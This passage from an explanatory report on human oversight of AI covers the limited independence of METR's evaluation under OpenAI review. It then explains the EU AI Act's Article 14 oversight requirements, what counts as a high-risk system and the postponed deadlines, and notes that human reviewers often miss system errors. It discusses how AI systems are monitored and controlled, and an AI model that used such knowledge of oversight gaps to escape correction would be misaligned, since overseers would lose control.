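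Such reports are also only partly independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

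Most of the human review described here is voluntary. But Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

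The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

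Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

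There are two main groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is systems for listed uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and justice, though some that pose no significant risk are exempt. An LLM judge that marks students' essays would normally be high-risk, because the list includes evaluating learning outcomes. The same model wouldn't be high-risk merely because it graded a chatbot's replies for a developer, and ordinary content moderation isn't on the list.

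None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the EU amended the Act first. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

Article 14 is mostly about what overseers must be able to do, and it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A developer could give reviewers clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a button to override the system, and still not know whether they notice its mistakes. In the experiments described earlier, warnings did not work reliably, and people often followed wrong suggestions they were free to reject. An organisation that wants evidence of effective oversight would have to test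 its reviewers on cases with known answers and have people independently rate a random sample of the system's decisions, neither of which Article 14 expressly requires.
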